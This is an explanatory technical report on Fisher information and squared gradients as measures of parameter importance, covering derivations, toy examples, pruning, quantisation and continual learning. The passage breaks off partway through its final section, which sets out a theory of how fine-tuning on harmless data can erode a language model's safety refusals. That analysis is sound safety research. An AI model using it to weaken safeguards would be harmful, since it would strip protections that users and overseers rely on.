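# Fisher information and squared gradients as measures of importance in neural networks

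## What is Fisher information, and why would a squared gradient measure importance?

Fisher information measures how sharply a probability distribution changes when its parameters change. It is named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose 1922 paper on the foundations of statistics is the usual reference. Statisticians use it to work out how precisely data can determine a parameter's unknown value. The more a slight change in that value would alter the probability of the data, the more precisely the data can determine it.

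Machine-learning researchers also use the same formula to estimate which parameters of a neural network matter when they want to shrink, retrain or explain it. The formula applies because a network that assigns probabilities to outputs defines a distribution with parameters, often billions of them. A popular method is to run the network on some examples, compute how fast the log-probability of an output changes with each parameter, square those rates and average them over the examples. The result is Fisher information or a closely related quantity.

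Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, scored every layer of four language models this way, averaging over the parameters in the layer, and read a high score as a sign that the layer is sensitive to the task. In two small Llama models, the scores were mostly high in the early layers, fell with depth, and rose again near the end. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) computes a similar score for each of a model's 28 layers, but sums over seven weight matrices instead of averaging. Whether the high-scoring layers are the important ones depends on what the score measures and on what "important" means.

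### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, most of which are called weights. Here $\theta$ is the full list of parameters and $\theta_i$ is one of them. The last step of a classifier or language model assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$ for an input $x$. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

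The log-likelihood of an output, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model gives probability 0.25 to the word that actually comes next, the log-likelihood of that word is $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$. The log-likelihood of a whole response is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the training examples. In this example it is 1.39, and it would be 0 if the model had given that word probability 1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

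The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one per parameter, and it shows which way to adjust each parameter. If the derivative for some weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 while holding the others fixed raises the loss by about 0.002. Gradient-based importance scores are practical only because an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward sweep through the network. The derivative of a single output's log-probability with respect to a parameter is called the log-likelihood gradient. Statisticians call it the score, but this report uses the longer term to avoid confusion with importance scores.

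### The Fisher matrix and its diagonal

Take an input, draw an output at random using the probabilities that the model itself assigns, and compute the log-likelihood gradient for that output. Call this list of derivatives $g$. Another draw gives another $g$. The Fisher information matrix is the average of the products of its entries, over inputs from the data and over outputs from the model:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, g\, g^{\top} \right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

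The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $g_i$ times $g_j$. A network with a billion parameters would need a matrix of $10^{18}$ entries, so in practice almost everyone keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^{2} \right].$$

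*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) gives this form for the diagonal Fisher. The inner average is over the model's own outputs, so it doesn't use the dataset's labels. Many researchers use those labels instead, which gives a different quantity called the empirical Fisher.

Why square the gradient? Because its plain average is always zero, for any input and any parameter. The proof takes one line. The derivative of a logarithm is $\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_i}$, and the average weights each output by $p$, so the two factors cancel:

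$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{1}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \frac{\partial p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\, 1 = 0.$$

Because the probabilities must add up to one, a change that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely by the same total. The derivative of the log-probability therefore averages to zero over the model's outputs. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) notes that, since this first moment is zero, the second moment, $F_{ii}$, is also the variance. A large $F_{ii}$ means that the derivative varies widely across the possible outputs, so changing $\theta_i$ makes some outputs much more likely at the expense of others. If $F_{ii}$ is zero, an infinitesimal change in $\theta_i$ doesn't change any of the probabilities.

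### From squared gradients to a shift in the output

That intuition has an exact version, and it is the main reason for taking squared gradients seriously. It needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\, \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average log-probability lost by predicting with $Q$ instead of $P$ when the outputs come from $P$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

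Now change the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + d$, where $d$ is a list of small changes, and ask how large the KL divergence is between the old output distribution and the new one. For a single input it equals the average of $\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+d}(y)$ over outputs from the old distribution (the input $x$ stays fixed, so it can drop out of the notation). A Taylor expansion of the second logarithm gives

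$$\log p_{\theta+d}(y) \approx \log p_\theta(y) + d^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} \left( \nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y) \right) d,$$

where $\nabla^2$ stands for the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract this from $\log p_\theta(y)$ and average. The constant terms cancel. The linear term becomes $-d^{\top}\mathbb{E}[g]$, which is zero by the argument above. So the whole shift, to leading order, comes from the second derivatives:

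$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y) \right] d.$$

It remains to turn second derivatives into squared first derivatives. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} - g\, g^{\top}.$$

The average of the first term on the right is $\sum_y \nabla^2 p_\theta(y)$, the second derivative of a sum that always equals one, and so it vanishes. The average of the other term is minus the Fisher matrix. Hence, after averaging over inputs as well,

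$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F\, d.$$

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, go through the same step from second derivatives to products of first derivatives. Pang and colleagues state the conditions: the set of possible outputs must not depend on the parameters, the probabilities and the divergence must be twice differentiable, and swapping derivatives with sums must be valid. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary and gives every token a positive probability, so only the smoothness condition needs much thought. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the divergence with the new distribution first and gets the same leading term, because the direction of the divergence makes no difference at this order.

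For a change $\varepsilon$ in a single parameter, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} F_{ii}\,\varepsilon^2$. If two parameters are each changed separately by the same small amount, the one with the higher diagonal Fisher shifts the output distribution further. This theorem about squared gradients covers only small changes of equal size, and it does not determine whether the shift makes the predictions better or worse.

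### When the Fisher matrix is the curvature of the loss

The Hessian of a function is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. As derived above, $F$ equals the expected Hessian of the loss, the average of $-\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, when the outputs come from the model's own distribution. The training loss uses recorded labels instead, so its Hessian averages the same second derivatives over a different distribution of outputs. This is the sense in which Martens treats $F$ as an approximation to the Hessian of the training loss.

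Kunstner and colleagues show that the approximation is exact if the model's output probabilities match those of the data for every input. It is also exact if the weights enter linearly before the final conversion to probabilities, as in logistic regression. The second derivatives then do not depend on the label, so it does not matter where the labels come from; *On the complexity of logistic regression models* (2019) uses the same equality. A deep network generally meets neither condition, and Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap by an expression that grows with the model's errors on the data and with the curvature of the network function. The Hessian of a network's training loss can also have negative curvature, whereas the Fisher matrix cannot, because $d^{\top} F d$ is the average of the square $(g^{\top} d)^2$.

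The link between $F$ and the Hessian lets us use a measure of how much the output changes to estimate how much the loss rises. At a minimum of the training loss the slope is zero, so if $F$ is also close to the Hessian, $\tfrac{1}{2} d^{\top} F d$ approximates the increase in loss from a small change $d$. Away from a minimum, the change in loss also includes a slope term, which can easily be larger than the quadratic one.

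### A model with one weight

The smallest useful example has two possible outputs, 0 and 1, a single weight $w$ and an input fixed at 1. The probability of output 1 is the logistic function

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}.$$

The log-likelihood gradient is $1 - p$ if the output is 1 and $-p$ if it is 0, or in short the output minus the probability. Its average is $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$, as it must be. Its average square is

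$$F = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p).$$

| Weight | Probability of output 1 | Fisher information | Probability after raising the weight by 0.1 | Predicted shift, in nats | Exact KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.525 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.891 | 0.00052 | 0.00051 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.984 | 0.000088 | 0.000086 |

The approximation is good for a step of this size, but the weight scores higher when it contributes nothing. At $w = 4$, the weight is the only reason the model is 98% confident, and its Fisher information is 0.0177. At $w = 0$, the model would behave identically without the weight, yet its Fisher information is 0.25, about fourteen times as high. This is the maximum value of $p(1-p)$, a ceiling that also appears in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026). The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens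 toward the ends, so a small change in the weight moves an undecided model's output much more than a confident one's. Fisher information measures how easily the output would move from its current value, not how much the weight contributed to that value.

The example also shows that Fisher information leaves out the slope of the loss. Suppose that 80% of the recorded labels are 1 and the weight is still 0. Raising the weight by 0.1 lowers the average loss by 0.02875 nats, and lowering it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.03125 nats. The slope contributes −0.03 to the first change and +0.03 to the second, and the curvature adds 0.00125 to both. Fisher information captures only the curvature term, so it doesn't distinguish the step that reduces the loss from the one that increases it.

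Adding a second weight shows what the diagonal ignores. Suppose the probability depends on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, with both weights at 0. Each weight has a diagonal Fisher of 0.25, and the off-diagonal entry is also 0.25. If one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the sum and the output stay the same, but the diagonal predicts a shift of 0.0025 nats. If both rise by 0.1, the full matrix predicts a shift of 0.005 nats, while the diagonal again predicts 0.0025. Using one number per parameter is therefore a heavy simplification when parameters interact, as they nearly always do in a network.

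The formula is nearly the same for a larger network with two possible outputs. Let $s$ be the number that the logistic function converts into the probability $p$. By the chain rule, which *Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies in this setting, a parameter's diagonal Fisher on a given input is $p(1-p)$ times the square of $\partial s / \partial \theta_i$. A parameter can therefore score high because the model is undecided on the examples in question or because $s$ is sensitive to the parameter, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

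### Adam and its running average of squared gradients

Squared gradients also turn up inside the standard method for training networks, the Adam optimiser, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which is still in everyday use (Pang and colleagues train with AdamW, a close variant). At step $t$ Adam computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on a small batch of examples and updates two running averages for each parameter. One follows the gradient with its sign, the first moment: $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$. The other follows its square, and it is the accumulator: $v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$. Both start at zero, which biases them towards zero at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get corrected values $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The parameter then moves according to

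$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Dividing by the root of the accumulator has a notable effect: if every gradient of a parameter were a hundred times as large, numerator and denominator would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same, apart from the negligible $\epsilon$. In most conditions no step is much larger than $\alpha$. Kingma and Ba describe the accumulator as an approximation to the diagonal Fisher, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) takes them at their word by reusing it as a ready-made substitute.

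### Four meanings of "important"

Calling a parameter or component important can mean any of four things, and researchers shift between these meanings. *SLE-FNO* (2026) introduces the Fisher matrix as a measure of how sensitive a model's output distribution is to its parameters, but soon afterwards describes a diagonal entry as measuring a parameter's importance to earlier tasks. Van de Ven more carefully calls the diagonal a proxy for importance, reasoning that it measures how much the output would change under small changes to each parameter.

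The KL expansion directly supports only the meaning of importance that van de Ven's reason describes, which is local sensitivity, or how far the output distribution moves when a parameter changes slightly. Elastic Weight Consolidation, the method he studies, uses this sensitivity when training a network on a new task. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_{ii} (\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2$, where $\hat\theta$ are the weights learned on the old task and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This penalty is the KL expansion without the off-diagonal entries. As long as the weights stay close to their old values, it approximates how far the network's behaviour on the old inputs has drifted.

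Setting a weight to zero or removing a whole component is a large change to a network. Pruning methods need to predict how much damage it will do, and some use squared gradients for this. *BOSCH* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Kwon and colleagues that uses an empirical Fisher approximation of the loss to rank attention heads, the units through which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. But a Taylor expansion around the present weights is not guaranteed to be accurate over so large a change. In the one-weight model, the score was highest at the weight value where removal would change nothing. Importance can also be measured directly by removing a head. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) defines it as the share of output tokens that change when a head is removed. In the first layer, that share was about 15% per head for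 a one-billion-parameter model and about 5% for a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family.

A causal role in a behaviour is more specific still. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one component may retrieve the fact while another keeps the sentence grammatical. Nudging or removing either could lower the probability of "Paris", so the answer is sensitive to both. An average of squared derivatives doesn't distinguish the two roles. To do that, a researcher has to intervene on the components and compare the effects across prompts that call for different facts.

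Importance can also mean which parameters will move, or which are worth training, when the network learns something new. On the question of which are worth training, *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) reports that squared gradients from a first task helped to pick out attention heads that were useful for learning later tasks. They beat a choice based on how concentrated each head's attention was by 18.9 percentage points on average, though the advantage ranged from 1.4 to 38.9 points over five random seeds. The KL expansion cannot predict how far a parameter will move, because it takes the parameter change $d$ as given. During training, the optimiser determines $d$ step by step from gradients whose signs are lost when they are squared.

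## Does a high score mean that removing or moving a parameter does damage?

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. This changes a weight $\theta_i$ by $-\theta_i$, which gives us the parameter change needed for the KL expansion. We can then predict the damage from the size of that change and the diagonal Fisher. The prediction rests on several assumptions, which can fail even in very small examples.

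### The removal score and its assumptions

The surest way to find out what a weight contributes is to delete it and measure the loss again, but a network has far too many weights for that. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), LeCun, Denker and Solla estimated the result from derivatives instead. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, go through the argument, which starts from a Taylor expansion of the training loss $L$, with Hessian $H$, for a parameter change $d$:

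$$L(\theta + d) - L(\theta) \approx \nabla L^{\top} d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H\, d.$$

If only weight $i$ changes, and it changes to zero, the right-hand side becomes

$$-\theta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_i^2 H_{ii}.$$

LeCun and colleagues assumed that the network had finished training, so that the average gradient is zero and the slope term vanishes. They also assumed that the change is small enough for third and higher derivatives not to matter. Their last assumption was that weights do not interact. This leaves only the diagonal of $H$, and it makes the damage from removing many weights equal to the sum of the damages from removing each one. In 2018 Theis and colleagues replaced $H_{ii}$ with the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which gives the removal score:

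$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_i^2 F_{ii}.$$

The replacement also requires the Fisher matrix to be close to the Hessian of the loss. However, the removal score corrects a fault of the diagonal Fisher. In the one-weight logistic model, the Fisher information is highest when the weight is 0, even though removing the weight would then change nothing. The removal score is correctly 0 in this case.

The score can be positive even when the average gradient is zero, because gradients of opposite sign cancel in the average but their squares don't. Away from an optimum, leaving out the slope term can give the forecast the wrong sign. For example, if the logistic weight is 1 and half of the labels are 1, the best weight is 0. The removal score predicts a loss increase of 0.098 nats, but setting the weight to zero lowers the loss by 0.120 nats, because the omitted slope term is −0.231. Theis and colleagues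 nevertheless found that including the slope term made their pruning worse. In a network close to its optimum, the remaining average gradient may be mostly sampling noise.

### How far the weight has to travel

The assumption of a small change is harder to defend, because training may leave a weight far from zero. When the logistic model is at its optimum, its probability of a 1 equals the share of 1s among the labels. With a weight of 4, the removal score is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16 \times 0.0177 = 0.14$ nats, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.60 nats, from 0.09 to 0.69.

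| Trained weight | Diagonal Fisher | Removal score, in nats | Actual rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.141 | 0.603 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.044 | 0.676 |

The forecast is fairly accurate for a weight of 1 and gets steadily worse for larger weights. Removing the weight of 6 does the most damage, but that weight has the lowest removal score. The diagonal Fisher alone ranks all four weights in the reverse order of the damage done by removing them.

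The trouble is that both scores use the curvature at the trained value, where the model is confident and the logistic curve is flat. On the way to zero the weight passes through the steep middle. In this model the exact cost of removing a positive weight $w$ is

$$L(0) - L(w) = \int_0^{w} u\, F(u)\, du,$$

and holding $F(u)$ at its final value $F(w)$ turns the integral into the removal score.

Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, start from the same objection and define a weight's importance as its distance from zero, where the Fisher information sets the length of each small step. In the one-weight model this distance is $\int_0^w \sqrt{F(u)}\, du$, which gives 0.48, 0.87, 1.30 and 1.47 for the four weights in the table and ranks them correctly. If $F$ were constant along the path, the distance would be $|\theta_i|\sqrt{F_{ii}}$,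 the square root of twice the removal score, and would rank weights in the same order as that score.

Berman and colleagues compared these criteria on two small image classifiers, a fully connected network and a vision transformer with about 540,000 parameters. They trained each on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, with five random seeds, and pruned from 0 to 100% of the weights. The criteria that combine a weight's size with its Fisher information beat both size alone and the diagonal Fisher alone in all four pairings of network and dataset. In three of the four, the diagonal Fisher alone did worse than removing the smallest weights. (Berman and colleagues call the diagonal alone "Fisher pruning", although the formula of Theis and colleagues already contains the squared weight.) So a high diagonal Fisher is a poor guide to which weights a network needs, and multiplying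 it by the squared weight improves it greatly. Following the curvature more finely along the path often added almost nothing, which suggests that the saturation in the one-weight model may matter less for ranking the weights of such networks.

### Weights that make up for each other

In the earlier model, only the sum of two weights matters. If all four entries of its Fisher matrix are 1, moving one weight by $+d$ and the other by $-d$ does no damage, while moving both by $+d$ does damage of $2d^2$. The diagonal alone predicts $d^2$ in both cases.

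Suppose we prune two weights, 3 and −3. Their removal scores add up to 9, but removing both leaves their sum at 0 and doesn't change the loss. If both weights are 3, the scores again add up to 9, but removing both raises the loss by 18.

*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, which Hassibi and Stork published in 1992, deals with this by letting the remaining weights adjust. It looks for the change $d$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2} d^{\top} H d$ while taking weight $i$ to zero. As Gollini Navarrete and colleagues derive, the answer and its cost are

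$$d = -\frac{\theta_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\, H^{-1} e_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\theta_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If $H$ is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{ii}$ is just $1/H_{ii}$ and the cost is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

The matrix of four 1s has no inverse, because moving the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions doesn't change the estimated loss. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.99 instead, the inverse exists. Removing the first weight and raising the second by $0.99\,\theta_1$ to compensate then increases the estimated loss by about $0.01\,\theta_1^2$, while the estimate from the diagonal alone is $0.5\,\theta_1^2$. A weight can therefore have a high removal score and still be dispensable, provided that the other weights are adjusted when it is removed.

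The obstacle is the size of $H^{-1}$. *WoodFisher*, by Singh and Alistarh (2020), uses the empirical Fisher instead of the Hessian. Since that matrix is an average of products $g g^{\top}$, one per example, an identity lets them build the inverse one example at a time:

$$(A + g g^{\top})^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} g\, g^{\top} A^{-1}}{1 + g^{\top} A^{-1} g}.$$

They work on blocks of weights, keeping the interactions within each block and dropping those between blocks. According to Gollini Navarrete and colleagues, they found that the inverse of the empirical Fisher is a good substitute for the inverse of the Hessian when the overall scale doesn't matter, as in ranking weights.

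### Pruning before training

Pruning before training would avoid the need to train the full network. But randomly initialized weights are far from an optimum, so the argument for dropping the slope term fails. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues therefore keep it in a criterion they call Fisher-Taylor sensitivity, $|\theta_i\, \partial L / \partial \theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^2 F_{ii}|$. The plus sign is odd, because setting a weight to zero puts a minus sign in front of the slope term, as in the expansion above. The formula as printed is the expansion for doubling the weight.

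The experiment used ResNet18, an image classifier, pruned once at the start and then trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Results were averaged over three seeds. The unpruned network reached 91.78% accuracy. SNIP, one of the competing methods in the table, scores a weight by its size times its gradient and doesn't use curvature.

| Criterion | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed | 99% removed |
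|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.35 | 87.59 | 83.47 | 78.28 |
| Size of the weight | 89.88 | 89.23 | 85.70 | 71.99 |
| Size of the gradient | 90.39 | 89.00 | 86.43 | 83.47 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 90.04 | 88.61 | 85.61 | 82.13 |
| Removal score | 90.20 | 89.50 | 86.97 | 83.74 |
| SNIP | 90.36 | 89.31 | 87.26 | 84.54 |
| Fisher-Taylor sensitivity | 90.55 | 89.47 | 87.24 | 84.85 |

At 90%, every criterion in the table is within about a point of random choice, and real differences appear only at the extremes. The removal score beats the diagonal Fisher at every level, as in the experiments of Berman and colleagues. But SNIP and Fisher-Taylor sensitivity never differ by more than about 0.3 points, which is roughly the variation between seeds, so the Fisher term adds little to the product of weight and gradient. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues also tried a version of Optimal Brain Surgeon, which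 got 77.60% at the highest level, below random choice. They attribute this to inverting only the diagonal, which gives the method no interactions to use.

On VGG19, a different image classifier, removing 98% or 99% of the weights reduced accuracy to 10.00%, the level of guessing among ten classes, under every criterion except random choice. Random pruning still gave 80.04% accuracy at 98% and 76.89% at 99%. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues attribute the failures to layer collapse. Criteria based on gradients tend to give low scores to the weights of wide layers, so a single cut-off for the whole network can remove an entire layer. The assumption that weights don't interact fails here, because removing one connection may do little damage while the others in its layer remain, but removing the last ones disconnects the network. Ranking weights by size led to the same collapse, so the problem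 is not limited to Fisher information.

The paper claims that one pass through the data before pruning prevents the collapse. But its VGG19 accuracies after such a pass are identical to the ResNet18 results to the second decimal, and so are the standard deviations. The VGG19 numbers look like a copying error and can't support the claim.

### Pruning and rounding language models

For large language models, the main criterion to compare against is Wanda, which needs no gradients. It scores a weight by its absolute value times the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, and removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output neuron. This score is closely related to the removal score. Let a layer compute $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $(\partial L/\partial y_i)\, x_j$, so the diagonal Fisher of $W_{ij}$ is the average of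 $(\partial L/\partial y_i)^2\, x_j^2$. If $\partial L/\partial y_i$ and $x_j$ vary independently, the removal score is proportional to the square of Wanda's score times the mean square of $\partial L/\partial y_i$. That mean square is the same for all weights feeding neuron $i$, and Wanda only compares those weights with each other, so under the independence assumption the two criteria choose the same weights.

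In *F-WANDA*, Mishra (2026) notes that multiplying a neuron's scores by such a common factor has no effect, and uses the factor to decide how many weights each neuron keeps. Neurons whose outputs have larger squared gradients keep more. The comparison below uses two Llama-2 models with half their weights removed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. SparseGPT builds on Optimal Brain Surgeon.

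| Method | Perplexity, 7B | MMLU, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | MMLU, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.47 | 45.3 | 4.88 | 54.8 |
| Smallest weights | 14.89 | 25.9 | 6.37 | 30.0 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 41.5 | 5.97 | 51.0 |
| SparseGPT | 7.01 | 42.0 | 6.02 | 51.3 |
| F-WANDA | 6.85 | 43.1 | 5.93 | 52.4 |

Adding Fisher information improves on Wanda far less than Wanda improves on removing the smallest weights. It lowers perplexity from 6.92 to 6.85, or about 0.01 nats per token. The gains of 1.6 and 1.4 points on MMLU are more interesting, but each quality figure comes from a single run, and Mishra tested only Llama-2 models. When Mishra squared the average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients, MMLU on the smaller model fell back to 41.6, close to Wanda's result, which suggests that the squared gradients were responsible for the gain.

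Some hardware runs faster only if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Under that rule, F-WANDA can't remove more weights from some neurons than from others, so it reduces to Wanda, with a perplexity of 11.53 on the smaller model. SparseGPT does better at 11.00. *Wanda++* (2025) reports a bigger improvement under the same rule, with perplexity on OpenLLaMA-3B falling from 36.5 with Wanda to 23.9. It uses what it calls regional gradients rather than a Fisher score, so the result is evidence for gradient information in general.

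The theory suits quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, better than pruning, because rounding usually moves a weight only slightly. *SFMP* (2026), a method for choosing how precisely to store each part of a language model, makes the same assumptions as the removal score: the average gradient is zero, the Fisher replaces the Hessian, and interactions are negligible. Only the displacement differs, so the predicted damage is half the squared rounding error times the diagonal Fisher, summed over the weights.

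Rounding also gives a better reason for ignoring interactions. Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022), in *FIT*, treat the rounding errors as random, with zero mean and no correlation between weights. The off-diagonal terms then average out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} F\, d\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}\, \mathbb{E}[d_i^2].$$

If each weight in the two-weight example moves independently by $+d$ or $-d$ at random, the moves cancel half of the time and leave the loss unchanged. The other half of the time they add up and raise the loss by $2d^2$. The average increase is $d^2$, exactly what the diagonal predicts. The weights still interact, but the effects of the interactions cancel on average when the errors are uncorrelated.

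Choosing the roundings together can do better than average by letting errors cancel, but it requires the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix. *GuidedQuant* (2025) criticises an earlier method, SqueezeLLM, for ignoring all of these entries, and keeps those between weights that feed the same output. For one output $y$ with inputs $x$, that block of the Fisher matrix is the average of $(\partial L/\partial y)^2\, x x^{\top}$. A separate block for every output takes a lot of computation and memory, so GuidedQuant divides the outputs into groups and uses one block per group. *REAL-Q* (2026) runs GuidedQuant with four groups per layer, and objects that sharing blocks discards exact coupling between outputs and makes the matrix less precise.

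### Protecting weights during further training

A forecast of damage can also serve as a warning. Elastic Weight Consolidation, the method van de Ven studies, penalises movement away from the old weights in proportion to the diagonal Fisher. The penalty follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a network has learned task A and must now learn task B without access to the data from A. If the two datasets are independent given the parameters, then

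$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

Everything that task A has to contribute is in the posterior $p(\theta \mid A)$, the distribution over parameters after seeing its data. Nobody can write that down for a large network, so the method approximates it by a Gaussian centred on its peak $\hat\theta$, the weights learned on A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola. It has zero slope at the peak, and with a flat prior its curvature there is $N_A$, the number of examples in A, times the Hessian of the average loss on A. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher and keeping only the diagonal gives

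$$\log p(\theta \mid A) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{N_A}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2.$$

To find the most probable parameters, put this into Bayes' rule, change the sign and divide by the number of examples in B. The quantity to minimise is

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_A}{N_B}.$$

This derivation gives $\lambda = 10$ for 10,000 old examples and 1,000 new ones. In practice, people tune $\lambda$ to get the balance they want between old and new tasks.

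The penalty protects the network's output only on inputs like those in A, so it doesn't protect abilities that those inputs don't require. It also has the same faults as the removal score. With $\lambda = 1$, moving the logistic weight from 4 to 0 adds a penalty of 0.14 nats but raises the loss on the old task by 0.60 nats, so a confident prediction gets too little protection. In the two-weight example, the penalty is just as large for moving the weights in opposite directions, which is harmless, as for moving them together, which does damage.

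### Does fine-tuning inevitably undo safety training?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can weaken those refusals even when the data are harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains this weakening with Fisher information and argues that it is inevitable under certain conditions.

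They represent a skill, such as refusing, as a reference distribution of prompts and ideal responses, and assume the model reproduces this distribution exactly before fine-tuning. The loss of skill after a parameter change $d$ is then a KL divergence, which for small changes is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} d^{\top} F d$, with $F$ computed on the skill's prompts. An appendix relaxes the assumption and requires only that the loss of skill be at least this large, up to a cubic error.

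The eigenvectors of $F$ are directions in parameter space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the KL divergence along it. Springer and colleagues call the space spanned by the $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues the sensitive subspace. If fine-tuning moved a model with $n$ parameters in a random direction, only about $k/n$ of the squared distance would fall inside that subspace, and the skill would barely change. Some defences remove the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in this subspace.

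The theorem is about why a safe start may not last. Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and treat training as a continuous flow, in which the parameters move at velocity $-g$. The velocity changes as the parameters move, and expanding the path to second order around the starting point $\theta^*$ gives

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\, g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, (\nabla g)\, g + O(t^3),$$

where $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and $t$ is the training time. The first term may avoid the sensitive subspace while the second enters it. With $P$ for the projection onto the subspace, the theorem requires that

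- the top $k$ eigenvalues all exceed some positive minimum, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$;
- the fine-tuning gradient starts out almost entirely outside the subspace, with $\|P g\| \le \varepsilon$;
- the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path inwards, with $\|F^{1/2} P (\nabla g) g\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

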